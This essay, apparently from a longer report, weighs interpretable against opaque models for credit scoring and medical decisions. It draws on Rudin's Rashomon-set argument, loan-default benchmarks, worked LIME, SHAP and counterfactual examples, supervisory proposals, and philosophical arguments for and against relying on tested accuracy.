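Rudin thinks that accurate readable models are common, and her main theoretical reason is the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. He used it for the way many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as every model f in a class F whose loss, or measured error, is within a margin θ of the best:

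Rashomon set = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(best model in F) + θ }

If the best model is wrong about 10% of borrowers and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about at most 11%. Rudin argues that a larger set is more likely to include a model that people can read.

A calculation by Semenova and colleagues shows why this might be true. Suppose that 1% of a class of 100,000 models are nearly as good as the best, and that 526 models in the class are simple. If the simple models were a random sample, the chance that none of them was good would be about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%, so the best simple model should perform almost as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1% of the models were good, 5,156 simple ones would be needed to make that chance as low.

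They call the random-sample assumption "artificial", and it is the weak point of the calculation because simple models resemble each other. If reoffending falls with age and then levels off, every model that fits a straight line to age will be wrong in a similar way, and adding thousands more will not help.

Their other argument avoids this assumption. If every complex model has a simple one close to it, and a small change in a model changes its loss only slightly, then for any good complex model there is a fairly good simple one. Whether the class of simple models is rich enough for this depends on the problem. Semenova and colleagues accept that nobody can check the most useful version of the condition in practice, because it depends on how models would perform on all possible cases rather than on the training data.

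Their experiments on 52 public datasets give some support. They made decision trees deeper or polynomial curves more flexible, and on every dataset the training error of the best model fell at first, then levelled off as complexity increased. These comparisons covered only families of fairly simple models, though, and did not measure how much a large neural network might improve the results.

Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs do not fully determine. Of two borrowers with identical forms, one may repay and the other default, and no model can predict which from the forms alone. Noise makes elaborate models perform worse on new cases, so analysts have to use simpler ones, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests running several very different algorithms to judge whether a readable model is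 worth looking for. If they perform similarly, the set is probably large and may include a readable model, though the analyst still has to find it.

### Equally good models can disagree about a person

If many models are about equally accurate, whether a bank accepts or refuses an applicant may depend on which one it happened to choose. Two models that each misjudge 10% of applicants can disagree on up to 20% of them, if they make their mistakes on different people.

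Rudin's argument depends on this, so she cannot treat it as a rare side effect. She expects to find a simple model in the Rashomon set when the set's models make diverse predictions. She also accepts that a small change in the data may lead an algorithm to a completely different model.

In the 2018 paper, she replies that this instability is an advantage. Experts can add requirements, for example that risk must never fall as missed payments rise, and choose among the remaining models without losing accuracy. Builders who want more stability can penalise complexity more heavily, although this leaves fewer models to choose from. She notes that other interpretability researchers disagree with her about the advantages.

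The reply is a convincing defence of readable models against opaque ones, because opaque models also disagree with one another, and a bank that picks one makes the same choice without seeing what it chose. But the reply doesn't help the refused applicant much. She can read the model to learn how the bank reached its decision, but not why the bank used that model rather than one that would have accepted her. According to Rudin, researchers can now list every good small decision tree for some datasets. A bank could use such a list to find applicants on whom the good models disagree, and send those cases to a person.

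### What readability costs on tables of data

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful inputs. Some of her evidence comes from lending. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, now FICO, told Breiman in 2001 that making his scorecard more complex did not improve its results on test data. The scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain the model. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable and black-box models performed equally well on the competition data, but she was a contestant and gives no scores.

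Newer evidence is less favourable. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The most accurate was TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, which is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. A bank gives it past loans and new applications together, and it predicts the new outcomes without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that researchers still understand very little about how such models compute their predictions.

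The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen defaulter than for a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table compares TabPFN-3 with CatBoost and logistic regression. CatBoost combines many decision trees, while logistic regression uses a weighted sum that people can read if it has few inputs.

| Result | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
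|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, average over 14 datasets | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.715 |
| AUC with only 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| AUC when 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |
| Actual minus predicted default rate, in percentage points | +1.42 | −1.27 | +0.08 |

On average, the best opaque model correctly ranked about five more pairs per hundred than logistic regression, a difference that could matter to a large lender. The gap narrowed when data or defaults were scarce, and logistic regression outperformed CatBoost when defaults were rarest. Logistic regression also predicted the overall default rate much more accurately. TabPFN-3 underestimated that rate on every dataset, by an average of 142 defaults per 10,000 loans. A bank that notices this error can correct it by recalibrating the model's outputs.

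The gap was larger when Baesens and colleagues predicted how much of a loan a lender would lose after a default. TabPFN-3 explained about 54% of the variation in losses, CatBoost 49% and linear regression 34%. A bank that insisted on a linear model for that task would have made much less accurate predictions.

Rudin has a good answer to part of this. In the 2025 paper she criticises Breiman for treating linear models and the crude decision trees of the 1980s as the only simple models. Additive models and carefully optimised trees can be much more accurate, but Baesens and colleagues didn't test either of them, or any points-based score. Linear models are a special case of additive models, so the best readable model would probably have trailed TabPFN-3 by less than 0.05 AUC, though how much less is unknown. Baesens and colleagues also cite studies in which newer interpretable methods, including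 additive ones, often lost little accuracy.

She could also object that comparing methods on fixed data can't measure the gains from improving the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Reading the models let her team correct errors in the data and improve the inputs, which raised accuracy far more than changing the algorithm did. But a bank could use a readable model to clean its data and then train an opaque one on it.

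Her claim about noise has held up less well. In 2025 she wrote that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" on a multitude of noisy problems, "because they can't". Loan default is a noisy problem, yet tabular foundation models had the best score in 57 of the 70 tests that Baesens and colleagues ran. Their lead over CatBoost was small, and a statistical comparison gave a 43% probability that TabPFN-3 and CatBoost were equivalent for practical purposes.

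In other fields, the new networks do not always perform best. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost, another tree-based method, by 0.842 to 0.828 on a small diabetes dataset. It lost on two large collections of intensive-care records, by 0.792 to 0.819 and by 0.759 to 0.792. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabPFN scored an average of 0.026 higher than XGBoost across 49 datasets. All these models are opaque, so the results are only indirect evidence about readable ones. Still, the choice of method seems to matter on many tables, so it is risky to assume that a readable model will perform as well as the best one.

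Developers may be able to make part of a foundation model readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last step of such models with a weighted average of past outcomes. If three past borrowers have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the first defaulted, the predicted risk is 50%. On 55 datasets, this version performed about as well as existing foundation models. A loan officer could look up the three borrowers and judge whether they resemble the applicant. She still couldn't see why the network gave one borrower more weight than another, because the layers that measure similarity remain opaque.

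### Images and text

The claim that readable models lose little accuracy is weakest for images and text. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of weighted pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought major gains in image recognition, and she later wrote that they dominate work on images and language. She attributes their advantage to the lack of noise in this kind of data. The correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair", so a more complex model can keep getting closer to the right answer. Medical scans fit this explanation less well, because a faint shadow may or may not be a tumour.

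Rudin still thinks image models can be partly readable. Her group built networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, called prototypes. To identify a bird, such a network might match its head, throat and feathers to those of a clay-coloured sparrow, then add up the weighted similarities to reach a decision. The matches are part of the computation, not an explanation produced afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks her group derived them from.

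This explains more than a label alone, but much less than a points table. The reader can see that the network found two patches similar, but not which features made them similar. If a hospital's network matched two scans because the same machine produced both, the highlighted patches might still look sensible to a doctor.

An institution might make only the final decision step readable, if that step can be separated from reading the image or text. For example, a network could measure a lump on a scan, a doctor could check the measurement, and a points score could then combine it with the patient's age and history. This would lose some information, because the score could use only the features that someone had named. Nobody has a readable replacement of similar ability for a language model that weighs a whole set of bank statements at once.

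### A duty to try the readable model

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators could forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also offers a milder rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. She recognises that readable models take more expertise and computing to build, that many organisations lack the staff, and that companies selling secret models would lose money. She considers the extra effort worthwhile for decisions that can deprive people of their liberty or damage their health.

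Given the credit figures above, a bank could keep TabPFN-3 even under the strict rule, unless someone built a readable model that matched its accuracy. The milder rule seems more useful, because it would show the size of the accuracy gap and let a supervisor ask whether the extra accuracy justified the opacity. A bank that preferred its black box might put little effort into the readable model, although Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this. American supervisors already accept benchmarking as evidence about a model's design. They could ask that one benchmark be an additive model or points score, and have the validator check that the bank had tried to make it accurate.

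## The view that an opaque model may be used if its outputs are explained

Suppose a bank seriously tries to build a readable model, and its opaque model still predicts defaults better. Rudin's rules would let the bank keep the opaque model, but its validators, customers and supervisor would still need to know what drives the scores. Many banks and some supervisors think post-hoc explanations can meet this need if the bank adds safeguards for what the explanations miss.

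Their case starts with the harm done by less accurate models. A lender with a worse model refuses more people who would have repaid and lends to more people who will default. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a ban on complex models could keep banks and insurers from managing risk effectively and improving their service. In *AI’s impact on banking*, an article for the European Central Bank (ECB), Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) write that AI credit scoring lets banks extend more loans and reduce default rates, though banks struggle to quantify the benefits. SME Finance Forum (2026) cites best-case accuracy gains of up to 20% over traditional models and, in some studies, best-case capital savings of up to 17–25%.

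Some supervisors are stricter. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that under the standards of the United Arab Emirates' central bank, if a bank does not fully understand a model it bought from an outside supplier, it must treat the model as unfit for purpose.

### Three explanations of one refusal

An invented loan model with two inputs is small enough to explain by hand. One input is whether the applicant has arrears, meaning overdue payments, and the other is whether her income is low. The model predicts these risks of default:

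| | Income not low | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| No arrears | 10% | 15% |
| Arrears | 25% | 40% |

The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. Arrears alone add 15 percentage points to the risk and low income alone adds 5, but together they add 30, so the lender refuses an applicant with both. The extra 10 points come from the combination. A model with hundreds of inputs may contain thousands of such interactions.

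LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the area around one case. It makes altered copies of the case, runs the opaque model on each copy, and looks for a simple formula that reproduces the outputs. Copies closer to the original count for more. In its basic form, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where f is the opaque model, z is a copy and w(z) is the weight on that copy. The refused applicant has three possible altered copies: one without arrears, one without low income and one with neither. Suppose the original has a weight of 1, each copy with one change has ¼, and the copy with two changes has 1/16. The best weighted sum is then

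predicted risk = 3.6 + 23 × arrears + 13 × low income

where each problem counts as 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if she does not. The formula gives her a risk of 39.6%, close to the model's 40%. For someone with neither problem it gives 3.6% instead of 10%, because LIME put little weight on a case so unlike hers. If all four cases had equal weight, the figures for arrears and low income would be 20 and 10. The explanation therefore depends partly on what the analyst counts as "near".

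SHAP, or SHapley Additive exPlanations, uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players in a game. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the prediction. Vadrevu (2026), in *SHARC*, a paper that applies SHAP to models of bank capital, describes an input's share as its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. The formula is

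φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

In this formula, φᵢ is input i's share, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The term v(S) is the prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the values of a comparison case. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

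With two inputs there are only two orders. Measured against an applicant with neither problem, whose risk is 10%, the contributions are:

| Order | Arrears | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears first | 25 − 10 = 15 | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| Low income first | 40 − 15 = 25 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average (SHAP share) | 20 | 10 |

SHAP splits the 10 points from the combination equally between the two problems, and the shares add up to 30 points, the gap between 10% and 40%. An input that never changes the prediction gets nothing, and two inputs that always contribute the same amount get equal shares. The Shapley value is the only division that has these properties and also satisfies a rule for adding games together.

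Exact calculation soon takes a lot of computation, because there are more than a million sets to consider with 20 inputs and more than a billion with 30. A version called Kernel SHAP estimates the shares from a sample of sets, using a weighted regression. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model the bank can run repeatedly. Analysts can also average the size of the shares over many applicants to rank the inputs for the model as a whole.

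Finding the smallest change for a counterfactual explanation is a different problem. If x is the real applicant and x′ an altered version of her, the task is to

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 20%

Clearing the arrears would reduce her risk to 15%, and the lender would approve the loan. Raising her income alone would reduce it only to 25%, so the lender would still refuse her. Fixing both problems would also work, but that is a bigger change. The explanation is therefore "you would have got the loan if you had no arrears". With a real model, the analyst has to decide how to compare unlike changes, such as £2,000 more income and one fewer missed payment. The analyst should also rule out changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

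The applicant needs the counterfactual more than the SHAP shares. If she read that low income accounted for 10 points, she might expect a pay rise to cut her risk to 30%, when it would cut it to 25%. Neither figure is low enough to get her the loan. A validator learns more from the shares, because the counterfactual leaves out income's effect on the prediction.

### How banks use these methods

Explanation methods are already common in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), received responses from 118 firms. Of those using AI, 81% applied some explanation method. The most popular was feature importance, a general ranking of inputs, at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. Over half of firms used three or more methods. Yet 46% of firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding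 of the technology, while 34% reported a complete one. The Bank attributes this mostly to models bought from other companies.

The mix of systems has changed since then. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in the latest survey. In 2024, the closest category, foundation models, made up 17% of uses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the two surveys covered different respondents and questions. Even so, the 2024 figures may be a poor guide to current practice, because feature attribution suits a table of loan data much better than a paragraph of generated text. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a finding by Singapore's monetary authority that generative AI lacks established explanation methods.

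Credit scoring has changed less. Between May and August 2025, the ECB held workshops with 13 banks that already used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Singh and colleagues report that the banks mainly used decision-tree models for credit, and used neural networks mainly for fraud. None used generative AI to score credit. The ECB's summary, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), describes banks running AI models beside traditional ones, partly to be more certain they could explain the results. No bank let a model continue learning after deployment, so validators did not have to explain a model that kept changing.

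Most of the banks told the ECB that they could explain in detail how their systems reached decisions. Others could name the main risk drivers but not describe the full process. The banks did not share an understanding of "explainability", so two banks that claimed it could mean very different things. The ECB did not check these accounts, and Singh and colleagues caution against generalising from so few banks.

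For the preprint *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, mostly from European institutions, and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain their ranking. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for any system. Ease of understanding often decided whether colleagues would use it.

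One developer said that a credit model he had built, which used data such as app logins and cash-machine withdrawals, helped his bank expand its credit-card base by 40% while keeping risk acceptable. But the business team was used to regression coefficients and could not follow his SHAP plots, so he had to sort the patterns by hand into simple categories, such as "linear" and "inverse". Another interviewee used language models to put Shapley values into plain words, and a third stressed the need for constant manual checks. Rewording creates a new source of error, since a language model could turn "arrears, 20 points; low income, 10" into advice to seek a pay rise. A bank developer also said that finding counterfactuals for a big model required "a very expensive search".

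Two interviewees claimed that the ECB and the European Banking Authority did not allow black-box models in decision-making. This is hard to reconcile with the ECB's own account, in which a few supervised banks lacked full transparency about how some models reached their results. Both interviewees worked at the same bank, so they may have been describing that bank's cautious reading of the rules.

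Customers also need explanations they can understand. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex AI in technical detail, but still expects consumers to understand AI's role, its limits and what they can do if something goes wrong. It criticises firms that give technical explanations consumers cannot understand, or that explain how a model works without showing that it produces good outcomes.

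### Tiered standards and limited waivers

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that, for critical activities, supervisors could require banks to use either a readable model or an opaque one with sufficiently informative explanations. Because a single explanation method may not be enough, they suggest requiring several to suit different audiences. With the loan model, for example, the validator can use the SHAP shares and the refused applicant can use the counterfactual. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, add that authorities could advise banks on how to choose explanation methods and judge their effectiveness.

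The standard would rise with the risk of each use. A bank would need better explanations for a mortgage decision than for a tool that searches internal documents, because customers or supervisors may question the decision and an error could be costly. For high-impact uses, the bank would record how it addressed explainability, in enough detail for a supervisor to assess why the model made particular predictions.

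Developers might also have to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one. They could compare it with challenger models, including in scenarios with very different inputs. This test is harder than Rudin's milder rule, which requires developers only to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The case for a complex model would be weak if it outperformed its challengers on last year's applicants but did worse than them in a simulated recession.

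The most consequential proposal is a waiver for models that fall short of the explainability standard. A bank could get one only if the model performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler, more traditional models and its shortfall in explainability was limited. The supervisor would also consider how risky the use was.

The bank would then have to make up for the missing explanation with safeguards. It might repeatedly test whether the model gives consistent results under varying conditions, or have outsiders do so. It could monitor outputs, strengthen its data controls and add human oversight. A circuit breaker would stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions. For example, the lender with the 500 trees could suspend automated decisions whenever the share of blank telephone fields doubled within a week, and send the applications to staff. Where using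 the model could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank should be ready to withdraw it quickly after finding a flaw.

Capital calculations are a harder case, because a model that underestimates risk also lets the bank hold less capital against losses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing opaque models only for certain risks and exposures, or applying a stricter output floor than Basel III sets for traditional internal models. Suppose the standard formula requires £100 million of capital and the opaque model produces a figure of £60 million. The bank must hold £70 million under a 70% floor and £85 million under an 85% floor. The stricter floor cuts the bank's capital saving from £30 million to £15 million, which may weaken its incentive to develop a better model.

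### What the view has to show

The case for a waiver depends on the opaque model being more accurate, but explanation methods can sometimes help build a readable model that performs about as well. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes using SHAP to find a black-box model's most useful inputs, then training readable models on those inputs alone. On data from Lending Club, an American online lender, this approach performed comparably to the black box while using only 10 inputs, 88.5% fewer. A bank that got the same result on its own loans would have no grounds for a waiver.

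Developers can also narrow the gap by restricting the opaque model, for instance so that predicted risk never falls as debt rises. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* reports that such restrictions made a model more interpretable and had little effect on its Shapley shares. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* describes a slight loss of accuracy in a constrained credit model. A small loss may be worth accepting to rule out some absurd predictions in advance.

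Explanations must also be faithful, which critics say these methods do not ensure, and must cover the part of the model that people cannot follow. Vadrevu claims that SHAP turns an opaque capital model into a "fully auditable" one, but applies it only to the second of the model's two steps. The first step predicts the average return and volatility of several stock-market indices, and the second uses those predictions to calculate a possible loss under stress. SHAP's shares of the loss might show that the predicted fall in European stocks drove it, but not why the model predicted that fall. The shares add up with nothing left over, which guarantees correct arithmetic in the second step but does not show whether the predictions are sound.

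Even when an explanation is faithful, someone must be able to judge it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch supervisors' point that AI may break a rule requiring "plausible and intuitive" results and still estimate credit exposure better than traditional models. An odd-looking SHAP share, such as one for the blank telephone field, may therefore reflect a real pattern or a mistake, and the validator cannot use SHAP to determine which.

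The waiver's weakest condition is that the shortfall in explainability must be "limited". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that no measure of an explanation's correctness or completeness is universally accepted, and the ECB found that banks use the word "explainability" in different ways. A supervisor could compare two models' default predictions on the same loans, but has no equivalent test for how much of a model's behaviour remains unexplained. Without such a test, a bank with a very accurate model could call almost any shortfall limited.

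The safeguards also have to work in practice. According to the ECB, few of the 13 banks had automated validation tools or explicit fallback procedures for AI failures. A circuit breaker is of little use if the bank has no other way to process applications. Banks often automated decisions on small retail loans, and in some cases "human in the loop" meant only that someone would explain a decision if the customer asked. An employee in that role might correct a mistaken refusal after a complaint, but would not catch a bad loan before the bank made it.

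## The view that tested performance is enough

Supervisors have no agreed way to measure how good an explanation is, but they can count how often a model is wrong. Some philosophers think a properly measured error rate is all the evidence an institution needs. On this view, a hospital that has thoroughly tested a scan-reading network on patients like its own may rely on the network even if nobody can say how it works. Insisting on a readable model might harm patients if that model is less accurate.

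### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made an influential case for this view in 2019. His argument is about medicine and has five steps:

1. Doctors often know too little about the causes of disease to explain reliably why a treatment works.
2. Where causal knowledge is this thin, careful testing is a better guide to whether a treatment helps than a theory about why it should.
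3. An opaque model that does well in such tests is like a treatment that works for unknown reasons.
4. Choosing a less accurate model because people can follow it leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.
5. So hospitals should not put interpretability ahead of accuracy in such fields. They should limit each model to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

To support the first step, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Drug developers start with theories about disease, yet about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

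He supports the second step with evidence that plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, which researchers stopped early, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often than the control group.

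London adds that doctors' reasoning is opaque too. When a doctor adjusts a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, she often goes beyond the trial evidence and relies on associations that nobody else can inspect. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients outweigh the lost accuracy.

London also reads the pneumonia case differently from Caruana. A model that gave asthma patients a low risk of death was correct about their risk under standard care, so a hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more than standard care. Using it to decide whom to send home would have been a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that use. London thinks readable models can encourage this mistake, because people may assume that a clear association is causal.

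He is right that the data could not support the admission decision. But the researchers found the problem by reading a rule, before it could hurt anyone. Running the neural network without showing doctors its predictions would not have exposed the problem as long as asthma patients kept getting intensive care. Only a trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have revealed it, and that would have put patients at risk.

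### Reliability as a reason for belief

The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky cup from a bad one, makes the next cup more likely to be good. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this idea to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. Under their "computational reliabilism", a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it.

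Goldman did not require people to show that the process they use is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask for reasons, and name four sources:

- verification, which checks that the program correctly solves the underlying mathematical model, and validation, which compares its results with the real world;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether structurally different models give the same result;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use;
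- expert knowledge.

They consider expert knowledge by itself a rather weak source of reliability, and verification and validation stronger ones. They offer no way to measure how much reliability each source adds. They also want evidence that the sources are themselves reliable, but admit they can't say where this chain of evidence ends.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the view to medicine. They imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in trusting a dose if the program is reliable, even though they cannot follow the calculation. They doubt that using a second program to explain the first would help, because the second is opaque too. If it produced a heat map, a doctor would still need a reason to believe that the map shows what dose-AI did.

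Some of the four sources are weaker for trained models than for simulations. Programmers can check a climate simulation's code against the physics equations it implements, but the loan model with 500 trees has no established theory of default to be checked against. Robustness analysis, like benchmarking, can miss a mistake shared by models trained on the same data.

Durán and Jongsma accept that medical AI needs adjusted and additional sources of evidence for reliability. One addition is transparency, which they call necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. If they keep transparency as a requirement, their position is closer to that of the banks that combine explanations with tests than to London's. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán again defends reliability as an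 alternative to justification through an algorithm's internal mechanisms, drawing the evidence from formal methods, performance metrics, expert competence and the practices of research communities.

A recent objection is that a system's reliability does not give a doctor knowledge that its predictions are true. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) discusses a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The paper assumes that someone knows a thing only if her belief could not easily have been false. On that assumption, the doctor doesn't know that the prediction is true, even if she has evidence that the system is generally reliable, because it might be malfunctioning today and she has no way to check.

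This standard may be too strict. A laboratory machine can also malfunction without the doctor noticing, yet most people would say that she knows her patient's blood count. The laboratory checks for malfunctions by running control samples with known values, and a hospital could check a model in the same way by regularly giving it scans with confirmed diagnoses. Good evidence is also enough to justify an institution's reliance on a model, even though such evidence can fall short of knowledge.

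*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026) argues that people with a stake in a system must assess whether it deserves trust rather than assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. A hospital that has bought an excellent network but never seen any test results is therefore relying on luck. Its doctors don't have time to validate the network themselves, so someone else has to do it and give them evidence they can use.

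### Interpretability as a means to something else

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, and that institutions can often pursue that goal directly. A lender worried about discrimination can compare refusal and error rates across groups. A hospital worried about accuracy can test the model on more patients. If these checks succeed, it is unclear what inspecting the model's reasoning would add.

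How well her argument works depends on the institution's goal. It works well when the institution can state what it wants precisely enough to test, as the validator could once she suspected the telephone field, but less well when the goal is to find problems nobody has thought of. It also leaves open whether refused applicants are owed reasons for their own sake.

### How far a model resembles a drug

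A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a vendor can retrain a network and send hospitals the new version. The hospitals are then using a product that the original trial did not test. Even if the model stays the same, the trial results can be a poor guide when new cases differ from those in the trial (distribution shift). Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

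London responds that hospitals should keep auditing a model and reassess its accuracy as clinical conditions change. He also observes that patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in drug trials, so medicine already faces a version of this problem. A hospital could refuse updates until someone had tested them. This meets the objection in principle, but it requires a series of trials instead of one, and hospitals may not pay for them.

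Knowing a mechanism also helps people predict where a result will carry over. If a drug leaves the body through the kidneys, a pharmacologist can warn that the usual dose may be dangerous for patients with kidney failure, even if the trial included none. A validator who knows that a loan model gives higher scores to applicants who leave the telephone field blank can predict problems before the bank starts taking online applications. Grote makes this kind of prediction central to the debate in *The Allure of Simplicity*, where he holds that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may stop people from ensuring that results generalise, or from getting the best decisions out of doctor and machine together.

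London could reply that theories about what will carry over are often wrong, as with mastectomy, but those theories were about the human body. A points table is a complete record of what the model computes, so the validator doesn't need a theory about the model itself. She still needs one about the world, in this case that strangers applying online will leave the field blank, and it could be wrong. London's examples show that she should test that prediction, but they give her no reason to avoid reading the model, especially when a readable one is equally accurate.

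The analogy also depends on how little people know about the field. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts understand loads and materials well enough to base their confidence on explanations. Lending is probably between the two. Bankers have no complete theory of default, but they know how staff fill in forms and why people miss payments.

### Are human deciders any more transparent?

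A hospital that refused to use any decision-maker whose reasoning it could not inspect would have to dismiss its doctors. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. The reasons people give for a decision are often rationalisations that do not match how they made it. Research summarised by *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, found that people wrongly believe they understand human decision-makers.

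Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithmic decisions to be similar to those we give for human decisions. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining behaviour by treating something as an agent with beliefs and goals. For example, "She refused the loan because she thought he couldn't repay it" is a normal explanation, even though it doesn't describe the loan officer's neurons. This argument counts against requiring anyone to read a network's weights, but it doesn't support relying on test results without any reasons.

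Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that even if opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, it doesn't follow that it needs no more transparency than they do. People are opaque in similar ways that have changed slowly, so others have learned roughly what to expect. AI systems learn from very different data, with different goals, and change quickly. Hill worries that they could find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

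He has a point about unfamiliar errors. A bank knows that a loan officer may favour people like herself, and can check for that, but few managers would think to check for a bias towards applicants who leave the telephone field blank. A flawed model also repeats its error in every branch, while different officers tend to make different mistakes. But a model is much easier to test than a person. A hospital can run a network on 10,000 old scans, or on the same scan with one detail changed, and no radiologist could do the equivalent. London thinks this makes computer systems easier to evaluate and improve.

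People can also answer questions. *Critical Engagement* argues that transparency lets doctors treat a model somewhat as they would a colleague, by assessing the reasons for its judgements and revising their own, and that this should improve their decisions. Questions can help even if a colleague's reasons are rationalisations, a possibility that a defender of testing may raise. If a doctor asks whether her colleague noticed that the patient takes blood thinners, the answer can change the decision, however the colleague reached the first one.

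Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners they do not fully understand. They also argue that a reliable result does not settle what a doctor should do. Suppose a model flags 100 premature babies as being at risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, and 20 of them will develop it. Giving all 100 antibiotics immediately exposes 80 babies to side effects without benefit, while waiting for symptoms delays treatment for the other 20. Doctors can agree on these figures and still choose differently, so someone has to weigh the harms and take responsibility for the choice. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, beginning with the fact that being justified in believing a result does not settle whether acting on it is justified.

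### The testing that defenders ask for

London proposes demanding tests. Developers would specify the task a model is suited to, much as regulators approve a drug for a particular condition. They would test the model on several datasets that reflect the variety of real patients, and look for the conditions under which its accuracy breaks down. Before routine use, a prospective trial, which follows new patients forward in time, would compare the model with standard care on clinically important outcomes. Where people do the same task, a well-designed study would also compare their accuracy with the model's. Audits would continue after launch.

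Measuring patients' outcomes also partly addresses a worry the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised about reliability. A face-recognition program might nearly always identify the right suspect, yet make one mistake that sends an innocent person to prison. An error rate counts that mistake the same as a trivial one, but a trial that counts deaths or serious injuries at least measures how bad the errors are.

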